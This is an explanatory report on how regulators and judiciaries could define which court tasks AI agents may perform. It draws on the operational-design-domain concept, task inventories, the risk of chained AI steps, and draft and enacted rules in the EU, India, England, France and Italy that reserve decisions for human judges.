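# Defining a safe application space for AI agents in judicial decision-making

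## What a safe application space is and why courts need one

A safe application space is the set of tasks that a regulator has evidence to let an AI agent perform, along with their conditions and limits. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers state in advance which roads and weather a car can handle. Courts need an equivalent because their older systems only stored files and searched case law, while some newer ones take in a filing, identify it and act on it. Somebody has to decide which of those actions software may take, in which cases, and on what evidence.

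### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act by operating other programs, called tools, such as a case database, a calendar or an e-mail account. Agents are usually built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) use much the same definition in *Regulating AI Agents* and add that humans oversee such systems only to a limited degree.

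Suppose a tenant facing eviction asks the court to postpone a hearing because of an operation. A search tool can give the clerk the rule on postponements, and a chatbot can draft a reply if the clerk pastes in the request, but neither changes anything in the case. An agent told to handle the request could open the file, check whether the landlord objects, find a free slot in the judge's calendar, write the order, enter the new date and notify both sides. The last two steps take effect outside the program, so if the date is wrong, the tenant may miss the hearing before any member of staff has read the order.

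*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, makes the same distinction for banks, separating agents from chatbots by their power to call tools that alter something, such as a file or an account. The distinction is a matter of degree, though. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Interface's policy brief on liability, classifies systems by how vague a goal they can work from, how much their actions can affect and how far they adapt when circumstances change.

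By that measure, the system in Palm Beach County, Florida, is a modest agent. Butler (2026), in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, reports that when a lawyer files a document there, the system identifies its type, extracts the data and routes it to the right place. Butler also reports that the system has handled up to 5 million documents. Butler writes for the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, so the account is favorable. But Butler also warns that while a reviewer often catches a flawed draft, an agent can send a message or update a record before anyone reviews it, and can repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices.

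### The work around a judicial decision

Much of a court's work comes before and after the ruling. Suppose a builder sues a customer over an unpaid invoice. At intake, court staff check that the claim is on the right form, that the builder has paid the fee and that the court has the power to hear the dispute. They then open a file and enter the names, addresses and amounts. During case management, they make sure the customer receives the claim, track the deadline for a reply, book hearings and handle requests for more time. If the customer never replies, many courts can give judgment for the builder by default.

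If the customer does reply, for example by alleging that the roof leaks, the judge or a law clerk (a lawyer who assists the judge) researches which statutes and earlier rulings govern defective work. Fact-finding means deciding what happened. The judge reads the contract, looks at the photographs, hears witnesses, and decides whom to believe and which side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Applying the law means asking whether those facts meet the legal test, for instance whether a leak is serious enough to excuse payment. Drafting turns the result into an order with reasons, which the losing side can appeal. If the customer still does not pay, the last stage is enforcement, in which officials take money from wages or a bank account, or seize goods.

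Software is now used at nearly all of these stages. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public catalogue of such tools, and its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176, mostly European. Spain's filing platform, LexNET, extracts names from incoming documents and fills in the fields used to route them. A German project, StruKI, helps process legal aid applications and prepare cost orders when thousands of similar claims arrive together. Of the 51 tools added to the catalogue in 2025, 33 offer some kind of decision support, ranging from summarising texts to calculating scales for sentences and compensation, and 14 sort, allocate or move cases along. Many tools fall into two categories. CEPEJ had received no report of a decision process running without any human supervision. However,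 the catalogue depends mostly on what member states submit, and CEPEJ also found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on how these tools affect court work.

The stages affect one another, so an "administrative" task can be less safe than it sounds. If an agent enters the wrong date for the customer's reply, the builder may win by default without a judge weighing anything. If an agent asked only to summarise two hundred pages of evidence leaves out the photograph of the leak, it has still influenced the fact-finding.

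### The operational design domain

Engineers clear a self-driving car only for its operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions under which they designed and tested it to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. A car cleared for motorways in clear weather is not cleared for city streets, or for the same motorway in snow. It might cope well in those conditions, but the engineers have not cleared it for them because they have no evidence that it would.

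*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the concept to AI systems in general, including language models. Auditors at the time mostly examined a model's general properties without specifying its use, and because people could use it for almost anything, they could not determine whether it was safe. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than trying to certify vehicles in general. Under Khlaaf's scheme, assessors first describe the intended use: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, the protected characteristics (race, disability and so on) of those affected, and the assets at stake. They then assess the risks of each intended use separately. The scheme lists "law" as a single field, which is far too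 coarse for a court, but leaves users to refine it.

In 2026, Hsu and colleagues narrowed the idea to agents. They define the domain of a financial agent by its use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. They think a domain alone is not enough for an agent, because a car only carries people between two points, while an agent with the right passwords can do hundreds of things. So they add three elements: how far the agent acts without a person, which classes of action it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The domain and these three elements together form a claim that a test can prove wrong. The claim lapses if the agent operates outside any of the four, and a material change, such as a new underlying model, can also void it. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance and warn that experts in any other field would have to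 draw up their own.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) extends the domain to cover legitimacy as well as ability, which matters a great deal for courts. In its example, a robot could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it, so the corridor is outside the robot's domain during that hour. Similarly, an agent may be able to write a sound order dismissing a claim but have no authority to issue it.

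### From the motorway to the courtroom

The safe application space uses the same structure. It consists of court tasks, each with conditions and limits. For example, a regulator might let an agent reschedule a first hearing in a housing case if both sides have agreed in writing, the tenant has a lawyer and the new date falls within thirty days. The regulator might also cap the rate of wrong dates and bar the agent from cancelling hearings. If a condition isn't met or the agent is too uncertain, the agent stops and hands the case over to a person. Any decision the law reserves for human judges is outside the space, however well software performs.

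A system's developer normally defines its operational design domain, which states what the system is for. The regulator defines the safe application space, which includes only the parts of that domain where the evidence supports using the system, so it may be empty for a new product.

The analogy is useful but imperfect. A sensor can measure rain, but many of the conditions a court would like to set are legal categories that the parties dispute. Suppose an agent may process only undisputed debts, and a debtor writes back, "I can't pay this, and the heating never worked." This could be a plea of poverty or a defence, and a lawyer would want to know more, since broken heating may reduce what a tenant owes. An agent that treats the letter as a plea of poverty has made a legal judgment and left its space without any signal. Regulators can reduce the problem by choosing conditions that anyone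 can check from the file, such as the sum claimed or a ticked box, and by treating every free-text reply as a dispute, but the agent then hands over many easy cases to a human.

The other weak point is that a court cannot refuse a case because conditions are bad. A car that meets fog can pull over, and its passengers can take the train. The tenant's case has to go on, so every hand-over needs a person with the time and skill to take it. Delay is itself an outcome for someone in custody or about to lose a home. Staffing therefore belongs among the conditions of a court's safe application space, a requirement with no close parallel in driving. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 people who work in US state and local courts, and 59% reported staff shortages in the past year. A court that buys an agent because it is short of clerks may also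 have too few clerks to take the hand-overs.

### Who sets the boundary

"Regulator" here means whoever sets the boundary for a court system, which differs from country to country. Legislatures set part of the boundary. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, systems for the administration of justice can count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that enforcement is split between national market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office, which are general AI supervisors with no special responsibility for courts.

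In some other countries, the judiciary writes its own rules. Spain's judicial council approved an instruction on 28 January 2026 that bars AI from deciding cases, weighing evidence or applying the law autonomously, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a governance framework three weeks later, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026). Brazil's National Council of Justice lets courts build or buy tools and has set up a 15-member committee on AI in the judiciary that includes the bar, the prosecution service and the public defenders, according to the local news site Itabira Online. The council's rules also let judges buy their own chatbot subscriptions if their court provides nothing, subject to the council's risk criteria.

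*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes an interim policy, set by New York's court administration, that binds every judge and court employee and gives the courts' technology division control over which AI products they may use. The division's approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. A safe application space is meant to answer the question of which tasks are suitable. Williams found that judges have been left to improvise their own tests.

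Judicial independence limits all these bodies. It requires that a judge decide each case without instructions from the government, or from senior judges except through appeals. A supervisor can take a product off the market, but it cannot tell a judge how to rule in a case where the judge used that product. A ministry that ran a drafting agent for the courts would influence outcomes merely by choosing the model and the standard wording. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, therefore wants judges to oversee any new technology in their courts and regards access to a human judge as essential, according to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, scheduled its draft *Opinion No. 29*, on AI in judicial decision-making, for adoption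 in early November 2026.

Leaving the boundary to judges also has a drawback. New York's advisory committee consists of judges, administrators, practising lawyers and academics who serve when their other duties allow. Williams considers such a committee well suited to issuing guidance but badly suited to producing evidence, which a safe application space requires. The workable arrangement is probably for judges to decide which tasks are open to software, while technical staff or outside testers, answerable to the judges, measure how well the software does them.

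### How far judges already use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues e-mailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in their study population, and 112 (22.3%) responded. They sampled each type of judge in proportion to its share of that population. Linna believes the study is the first of its kind to use a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

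Just over 60% of the judges who responded had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work. Only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, while 19.6% used one monthly, 19.6% rarely and 38.4% never. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, and 15.5% used AI to review documents. Very few judges used AI for the ruling itself: 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, 4.5% to inform decisions and 1.8% (two judges) to make them.

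Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and judges who care about AI may have been more or less likely to respond than others. Answers also depended on the wording. When asked about tasks instead of tools, 51% of judges said they did not use AI in their work, including fifteen who had just named a tool they used. The listed products were general chatbots and assistants for legal research and drafting, so the survey indicates how judges use assistants but gives little idea of how many agents are at work in court systems.

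State courts seem similar, though the evidence is thinner. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, about half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, but only just over 10% of all respondents said that their court had built AI into its workflows. More than seven in ten said their court had no plans to do so in the coming year. Most staff who used AI relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. Institutional adoption is further along in Brazil, where 33 of the 51 courts that responded to the CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) had an AI project in operation.

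For now, individual chambers mostly set their own limits on AI use in American federal courts. Jaitley and colleagues found that a third of judges permit their staff to use AI, 20.4% prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a ban and 24.1% have no official policy. Several did not know whether their staff used it. In 2025, two federal judges' filings turned out to cite cases that do not exist. Wu reports in the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that the judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. The Los Angeles County Superior Court has since taken a more deliberate approach, a one-year pilot of a drafting and research tool restricted to certain civil motions.

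## Breaking court work into tasks that can be allowed or refused

Research and drafting, the two jobs in the Los Angeles pilot, each involve many steps, some much riskier than others, so a regulator needs a smaller unit to allow or refuse. It also needs a way to judge these units together, because a series of steps that look harmless individually can settle a case before a judge has thought about it.

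### Why the usual labels are too coarse

Two products called "AI for research" can do different things. One searches a case-law database by keyword or by area of law, such as family maintenance. The other reads the facts of the case before the judge, picks out precedents that seem to fit and suggests how they apply. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission (the EU's executive, not CEPEJ), describes the first as just a search engine and places the second in the AI Act's high-risk category, the class of permitted uses with the strictest duties. The second product has to pick out which facts matter, which is a large part of what judges do.

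Even a single search has parts that a user can't see. In *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, Guan, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied how five legal practitioners in China look for precedents. They describe a workflow with several stages, but the usual AI product lets the user control only the input and output. A regulator that approves "AI for research" therefore also approves everything the product does in between.

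"AI in sentencing" covers tasks too different to allow or refuse together. In *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) ran focus groups with British judges, who brought up at least three such uses: analysing sentencing data in bulk, gathering the guidelines and precedents for one case, and recommending the sentence. One judge thought that human involvement did more harm than good for minor offences, because individual preferences creep in. Another struggled to see any role for AI in the decision when somebody might go to prison. A ban on AI in sentencing would rule out the data analysis, while a general permission would also let AI recommend sentences.

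New York's court system has tried a different dividing line. Williams reports that its advisory committee on AI concluded that a judge may delegate drafting but not judgment. Judges differ, however, on where drafting stops. Members of the UK Supreme Court told Solovey and colleagues that they write their own judgments and regard the writing as part of the judging. The focus groups saw more room for software to draft in busy first-instance courts (the courts that hear a case first). The same rule would therefore permit a good deal in one court and almost nothing in another, depending on what each judge thinks drafting is.

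### The unit of authorisation

A workable unit for the regulator to allow or refuse combines six elements: the task, the type of case, the inputs, the tools and permissions, the model version and the form of human review. If any element changes, the regulator has to decide again. EU law already tends toward this approach. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of its use, as the provider describes them.

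The court in Los Angeles is considering letting clerks review requests for default judgment in debt collection cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) splits that review into single legal questions, which is close to the right level of detail, and puts an AI recommendation beside each. One question is whether the creditor sued within the legal time limit, given a date of last payment that the exhibits support. The table starts from that question. Its settings and changes are illustrations, not the court's rules.

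| Element | What the regulator allowed | A change that reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend whether the claim is in time | Recommend whether to grant the judgment |
| Type of case | Debt claims with no reply from the debtor | The debtor has written in and disputes the date |
| Inputs | The creditor's declaration and its exhibits | The declaration without the exhibits |
| Tools and permissions | Read the file | Enter the judgment in the court's register |
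| Model version | The version the court tested | The vendor's next release |
| Human review | A trained clerk answers each question with the exhibits open | A clerk looks only at claims the software flags |

Some of these changes look trivial to whoever makes them. Letting the software write to the register may take an IT department a few minutes, but it creates a different agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent's language model from the software that gives it access to particular tools. An agent that keeps the same model but gains a tool can do things that nobody tested.

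The type of case includes the level of court. Judges who spoke to Solovey and colleagues disagreed about whether software should set out the facts. One called the task extremely tedious on appeal, where the facts are mostly fixed, and would happily give it to software. Another mostly hears cases at first instance, where the facts may depend on who is telling the truth, and was firm that a human should do it.

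Human review is harder to fit into the unit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give it almost no weight in classification. A provider can't make a high-risk tool low-risk just by requiring a person to look at the output, since that doesn't change what the tool is for. A court has better grounds for including review in the unit, because the court controls how its own staff work and the vendor doesn't. But it should give credit only for review that catches errors, and an instruction in a manual isn't evidence that review does so.

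If each of the six elements had three settings, a single piece of court work would have 3^6, or 729, combinations, and no regulator can test them all. The practical answer is to authorise a few combinations and refuse the others until someone brings evidence for them.

### Making the inventory

Before a regulator can decide which tasks to allow or refuse, it has to know what people in the court do all day. It is better to start from the work as it happens without AI than from job descriptions, which don't show this, or from a catalogue of AI products, which only shows what vendors want to sell.

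Solovey and colleagues began by listing the tasks judges do. They held three one-hour group sessions with 12 judges in total: five from the UK Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the County Court. Each session covered current working methods before turning to AI. The researchers drafted the list from the first session and had the later groups correct it. The final list has ten categories, including pre-hearing preparation, deliberation, judgment writing, staff training and public speeches.

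The list is a good first pass, but a regulator couldn't use it as it stands. Eleven of the study's twelve judges sat in the High Court or above, and the study included no clerks, who handle much of the work on small money claims. One participant pointed out that about 1.5 million of these claims enter the system each year and most never reach a judge. The categories are also very broad. "Administrative and managerial" covers overseeing staff, reviewing paperwork, creating orders and managing cases. One judge would let AI handle every extension of time, because a mistake can be reversed, but hardly anyone would let it handle every order.

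So the next step is to watch people work, because self-reports miss things, as the contradictory answers in the survey of American federal judges showed. Watching also reveals by-products that nobody thinks of as tasks. A judge told Solovey and colleagues that when browsing the case papers, you come across things that don't fit and that you wouldn't have found otherwise. Reading the papers therefore gives a judge knowledge of their contents and sometimes a suspicion, and a summarising tool may supply only the knowledge.

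Interviews work best after that, when the interviewer can ask about particular steps. They often correct the researchers' guesses. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025), a study of American public defenders, the researchers expected legal research and writing to be the main use for AI but identified five areas of work. Showing people something concrete also helps. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), researchers interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them prototypes of unusual AI reading and writing tools, which prompted them to talk more broadly about what they need and what they would reject. Anonymity probably makes judges franker. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes hour-long anonymous interviews that revealed uses few people would have listed, such as updating forms and writing first drafts of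 opinion summaries for the public.

For each step, the inventory should record what the step produces and who relies on it. The second matters more. A judge who grants a default judgment relies completely on the clerk's note of "no reply received" and will probably never see the post itself, even though writing the note looks like data entry. One UK Supreme Court justice explained that an assistant might produce a chronology of events, but that the justice still goes to the individual documents when writing the judgment. In a court where the judge works from the chronology alone, it is a much riskier output and needs a separate entry in the inventory.

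For example, the public defender study's table lists one skill, reading the personal characteristics of judges, prosecutors and juries, in two columns. Lawyers use it both to make split-second choices in the courtroom and to plan the defence beforehand. Software might help with the planning but be useless or dangerous in the courtroom.

Specialists should then check the entries against the procedure they follow. In the Los Angeles project, the researchers worked with a court research attorney who specialises in default judgments to design an 80-minute training session for the 66 law students who took part. A specialist like this can identify which questions the law requires and in what order, so the regulator doesn't invent a procedure that the court doesn't use.

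### When harmless steps add up

An inventory of tasks encourages people to judge each one separately, which can lead to serious mistakes. Each step in a chain works from the previous step's output, so if one step leaves something out, later steps don't receive it, and the person at the end may have no reason to look for it. Suppose each of four steps loses or distorts an important point in 5% of cases, and the steps fail independently. Then 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%, of cases reach the judge with at least one such fault, even though each tool alone works without a fault in 95% of cases. Real steps don't fail independently. A later step might repair an earlier error, or the same model might write both the summary and the draft and repeat its own mistake.

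Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines classifies several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and together materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. The rule also covers agents that work through linked actions, if together those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component that would be exempt by itself, for instance because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment, loses its exemption inside such a system. Paragraph 76 still allows exemptions for functions that are "genuinely separable" from the system and whose outputs don't materially influence the case.

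The European Commission illustrates this with a tool for repetitive cases, such as thousands of passenger claims over delayed flights. The tool extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar claims together. It then searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning, and uses their outcomes to suggest a result and blocks of text for the ruling. A tool that only grouped the claims could qualify for an exemption as preparatory work. Grouping combined with precedent search and suggested text is high-risk, and the Commission judges the tool "in its combined configuration". The steps are judged together because a grouping error affects the later ones. If the software puts a claim with an unusual cause of delay in the ordinary group, it will retrieve the ordinary precedents and suggest the ordinary outcome.

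BSA, a trade association for software companies, objects to the rule. It argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that a company could take on high-risk duties because a customer it has never met built its modest component into something dangerous. BSA wants to put the responsibility on whoever uses the component for a high-risk purpose, and says the Act already puts it there. Sixteen arbitration bodies have also warned that the draft may put duties on the wrong actors, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. Legal 500's *AI In HR*, published on 12 November 2026, still calls the text a draft and gives December 2027 as the start date for duties on standalone high-risk systems.

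BSA may well be right about fairness to suppliers, but its argument is about who pays for compliance. Somebody still has to judge the assembled system, and in a court the regulator is well placed to do it. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation running its own internal pipeline can govern all the agents in it as one system. It does not have that control over outsiders' agents. The Commission reads this part of the high-risk category as excluding software that the parties and their lawyers use, so a misleading summary by the builder's AI can enter the file with no such check. A court can at least treat machine-written submissions as a separate kind of input.

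BSA's other complaint, that "material influence" has no reliable boundary, is harder to answer. The Commission regards checking the payment of court fees as purely administrative, yet a wrong result could stop a claim from being heard. It also leaves out software that builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating anything, though someone has to choose which events to include. These classifications depend heavily on what a tool is for. A court making its own list can ask the more practical question of which later step uses the output and whether anyone goes back to the original material before then.

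### From a recording to draft reasons

The customer in the leaking roof dispute refuses to pay the builder. In this example, the law lets her withhold payment only if she gave him a chance to repair the roof. At the hearing she says, "I did ring him about the leak, in March, and he never came back." The builder says nobody told him. Afterwards, software turns the recording into a transcript, the transcript into a summary, the summary into a list of issues, and the list into draft reasons for the judge.

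An error in the transcript can do damage: if "did" becomes "didn't", it reverses the customer's evidence. The European Commission leaves transcription outside the high-risk category because the tool doesn't analyse anything, though it accepts that mistakes may affect people's rights. At least this kind of error is easy to settle by playing the recording.

Suppose the transcript is perfect, and the software then reduces two hours of talk to a page that includes these sentences: "The customer complained of a leak. The builder said that nobody had reported it to him." Both are accurate, but the summary omits the phone call in March, the only evidence in her favour on the point that decides the case. At this step the software can influence the outcome. The Commission says its view of transcription could change once a system summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

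The list of issues makes the omission permanent. Working from the summary, the software finds nothing to contradict the builder, so it records as undisputed that the customer gave him no chance to repair. The judge should have had to decide whom to believe, a task that first-instance judges in the British study would not hand over, but that question is now missing from the list.

The draft reasons then say that the customer must pay in full because she never told the builder about the leak. They may be well written and legally sound, and a judge who compares them with the issues and the summary will find that everything agrees. The judge will discover the phone call only by remembering it or returning to the transcript, and a court that bought the pipeline to save time has given its judges a reason not to reread the transcript. The draft only repeats a mistake made two steps earlier, although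 draft reasons are the part that most people would worry about and the Commission classes drafting tools as high-risk with no exemption.

The easiest improvement on a check at the end is probably to send the list of issues to both sides before the judge starts writing, since the customer will notice at once that her call is missing. A more thorough change would reverse the order of work. The judge lists the issues, the software finds the passages of the recording that bear on each, and the judge writes the decision. Then the software compares the draft with the file and points out facts the draft doesn't address. The Commission would exempt that last step, provided the tool doesn't assess credibility or suggest how to answer the factual questions. The regulator can therefore refuse the original pipeline and still allow most of its technology.

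All this assumes that the steps run in a fixed order, but an agent plans its own steps. If a judge's assistant tells an agent to prepare the roof case for judgment, the agent might summarise the transcript and work from the summary, and the assistant would see only the draft judgment. A regulator that allows "transcribe" and "draft" would then have unknowingly allowed the summary too. The authorisation has to state which intermediate products the agent may work from, and require the agent to save them where the judge can find them.

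### The danger of cutting too finely

A regulator can make the opposite mistake by relying too heavily on the inventory, approving forty small tasks, each with its own test and vendor, without ever asking what they do together. Commercial software already combines features in this way. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance on the AI Act, gives the example of a hiring platform with several AI features, including an assistant for drafting interview notes and another vendor's dashboard of candidates' feedback. The features carry different levels of risk individually, but the platform as a whole is used to recruit people.

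Dividing court work into small tasks makes it easier to test. Whether a debt claim was filed within the time limit usually has a right answer, so a court can count how often the software gets it wrong. Whether a case is suitable for default judgment is much harder to score. But a reviewer who works through a list of questions may find every one satisfied and still miss something odd about the file as a whole that the list doesn't cover, such as a creditor whose employee signed hundreds of declarations on the same day. People tend to notice such things when they browse a file.

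Dividing the work this way also makes responsibility less clear. One of the British judges said that judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name and so have to check it. That is reasonable when a judge has one assistant, but with a dozen small tools from different suppliers, the judge is responsible for a result that nobody has followed from start to finish.

The sensible compromise is to test the pieces separately and authorise the chain as a whole. The chain ends where a person who has the original material makes their own decision. For the time-limit question in Los Angeles, that could be the clerk who reads the exhibits. In the roof case, the chain runs from the recording to the draft, because nobody opens the original in between. Without such a stopping point, a court's whole computer system would become a single unit, and BSA's worry about boundaries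 would come true. Courts could also make two additions with little effort. The clerk's checklist could end by asking, without any AI recommendation, whether anything in the file looks wrong. One named official should also keep a map of which tool feeds which and have the power to switch off a link.

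## Decisions kept for human judges however well AI performs

Once a regulator has listed court tasks and mapped how they connect, it can start excluding some of them from AI use. It may exclude a task because nobody has shown that software does it well enough, and that exclusion ends when somebody produces the evidence. It may also exclude a task on principle, because it thinks a judge should do it even if software did it perfectly. A vendor's 99% score would not be a reason to lift that exclusion.

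Courts seldom state whether they reserve a decision for human judges because of AI's current limits or because they think a human should make it however well AI performs. A rule that AI must not assess witnesses, for example, could rest on a belief that today's tools are bad at spotting lies, or on a belief that a person accused of lying should have a human listener. Both beliefs support the rule now, but the first will stop supporting it if the tools improve.

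### Would a perfect tool change the answer?

A regulator can test whether it is refusing an AI tool because of doubts about accuracy by asking whether it would still refuse a tool that never made mistakes. In Los Angeles, a clerk checks whether debt claims were filed in time. If software always found the right date, few people would insist on a clerk, so a refusal today reflects a lack of evidence that the software is accurate enough. But many people would want a judge to decide a prison sentence however well the software performed. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake in sentencing, since the law usually sets a range and leaves the judge to choose within it.

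This exercise can mislead when the evidence it needs can't be obtained. Suppose software recommends which defendants a court should hold until trial. The court can count how many of the defendants it released failed to return, but not how many of those it held would have returned. Comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases gives researchers only part of the answer. Software that assesses credibility is even harder to test, because in most trials nobody learns for certain who told the truth. A regulator may end up refusing such tasks indefinitely for lack of evidence. It should say so openly, so that the tool's supporters don't wait for a test that nobody can run.

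Recording why each decision is kept for human judges stops people from presenting discomfort as a principle. If the only reason anyone can give is that the software makes errors, the regulator should state the error rate at which it would let AI make the decision.

### India's draft regulations

The most detailed list of forbidden uses is in the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft that the court's AI committee published on 3 June. It would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. Regulation 20, which contains the prohibitions, is less strict about AI deciding cases and passing sentences than press summaries suggested. Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts*, for example, reported a bar on AI deciding cases, determining bail, passing sentences and evaluating witnesses' credibility.

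Regulation 20 of the draft bars courts from reaching a judgment, order or finding through algorithmic decision-making "alone", or solely on AI-generated material. No system may adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, and a judge must treat its output as advice and evaluate the question independently. Software may therefore propose a sentence, but the limits on bail are stricter. The draft bans "risk scoring" for any purpose, such as assessing flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or credibility. A separate clause bans using AI to predict or infer the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers.

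The ban on credibility scores has a gap. The draft defines risk scoring as giving a person a number or category that estimates how likely they are to do something in future, which doesn't cover whether a witness told the truth about a past event. A judge would probably read the ban to cover credibility scores anyway, because Regulation 20 names them. But a language model can cast doubt on a witness's account without giving a score. It can write that a customer's account of a leaking roof conflicts with her phone records, and that could pass as advice on an adjudicative question, which the draft allows.

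Regulations 16 and 20 also fit together awkwardly. Regulation 16 forbids using AI to predict how a dispute will end, while Regulation 20 lets AI advise on how it should end. A system trained on past rulings may use much the same calculation to conclude that the builder will probably win and that the builder should win.

A Chief Justice may relax other provisions of the draft but not its prohibitions, which the draft calls absolute and non-derogable. Some of these prohibitions are conditions rather than exclusions of principle. One bars using personal data to train AI without approval. Another bars unexplainable systems wherever they could materially affect someone's rights or liberty, so a vendor with an explainable system would satisfy it. The list can also be rewritten, and the Supreme Court's AI committee must review the regulations as the technology develops.

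For everything outside the list, the draft sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. Courts must look for chances to use AI that reduces delay or widens access, and anyone who refuses a tool must give written reasons. A safe application space has the opposite default and excludes any task without evidence. The draft narrows this difference by requiring an impact assessment, covering bias, error and security, before any approval.

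The draft regulations take effect in the Supreme Court or in a High Court's territory only when the Chief Justice there issues a notification, and no Chief Justice appears to have done so yet. Different provisions can start on different dates. The committee first asked for comments by 20 June, and The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* gives a later deadline of 15 July. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution in its comments.

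### England, France and Italy

England and Wales has a shorter rule with less legal force, since it appears in a position statement, not legislation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, commits the judges to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making" and guides senior judges and officials on what to adopt and how to oversee it. The legal news site Legal Cheek quotes its central rule that AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. A summary in Scottish Legal News, *England*, adds the assessment of evidence to this list.

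The word "displace" is hard to interpret, because a judge who reads an AI analysis first and then agrees with it has still reasoned, in some sense. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, wrote the statement and once used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He explained that he already knew the answer, could recognise an acceptable version of it, and took full responsibility for the text. These limits permit less than the statement's wording might suggest, and they are easier to apply. The statement relies on checking, and *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes its requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every output. The pilots behind the statement covered summaries, chronologies, transcripts, redaction and document analysis, all well short of deciding a case.

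In May 2024 the heads of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, asked an internal working group to identify possible uses of AI at the court and consider what they would mean for the judge's role and for human rights. The court published the group's findings in April 2025 (Cour de cassation, 2025). *IA et justice* (Vie-publique.fr, 2025), a government summary, notes that the needs the group recorded do not include decision support. This finding reflects what people at the court wanted and does not amount to a ruling that every such use is unacceptable. Because the Cour de cassation reviews how lower courts applied the law and doesn't retry the facts, its needs are also a poor guide to those of a busy family court. Across French criminal justice, AI was still at an early and largely experimental stage in June 2026, according to the *AI Justice Atlas* (Oxford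 Institute of Technology and Justice, 2026).

The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, limits what courts may use AI for. Article 15 always reserves for the magistrate, a term that in Italy covers prosecutors as well as judges, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. Spain's judicial instruction forbids AI to do similar things autonomously. The Italian article isn't limited to autonomous use, so a court can't satisfy it by signing a decision that software has in substance already made. The Ministry of Justice regulates the other uses of AI, which are organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling administrative tasks.

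Even a firm statute leaves borderline cases to settle. In July 2026 Italy's High Council of the Judiciary, which governs the country's judges and prosecutors, opened the way to experiments in which AI processes court files. It drew the boundary between reconstructing what a file contains and evaluating it. The list of issues in the roof case would test that boundary. Recording a point as "undisputed" sounds like reconstruction, but the software had to evaluate two people's evidence to do so.

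Other bodies state the principle and leave the detail for later. Justice Marvic Leonen, who chairs the Philippine Supreme Court's AI committee, told a legal audience that AI will never make a decision in court, according to the Daily Tribune's *Leonen warns against blind reliance on AI in legal practice* (2026). In the United States, the Center for Justice Innovation, a court-reform nonprofit, has called for keeping AI out of decisions to detain people. Some court guidance there similarly rules out uses it classes as "unacceptable risk".

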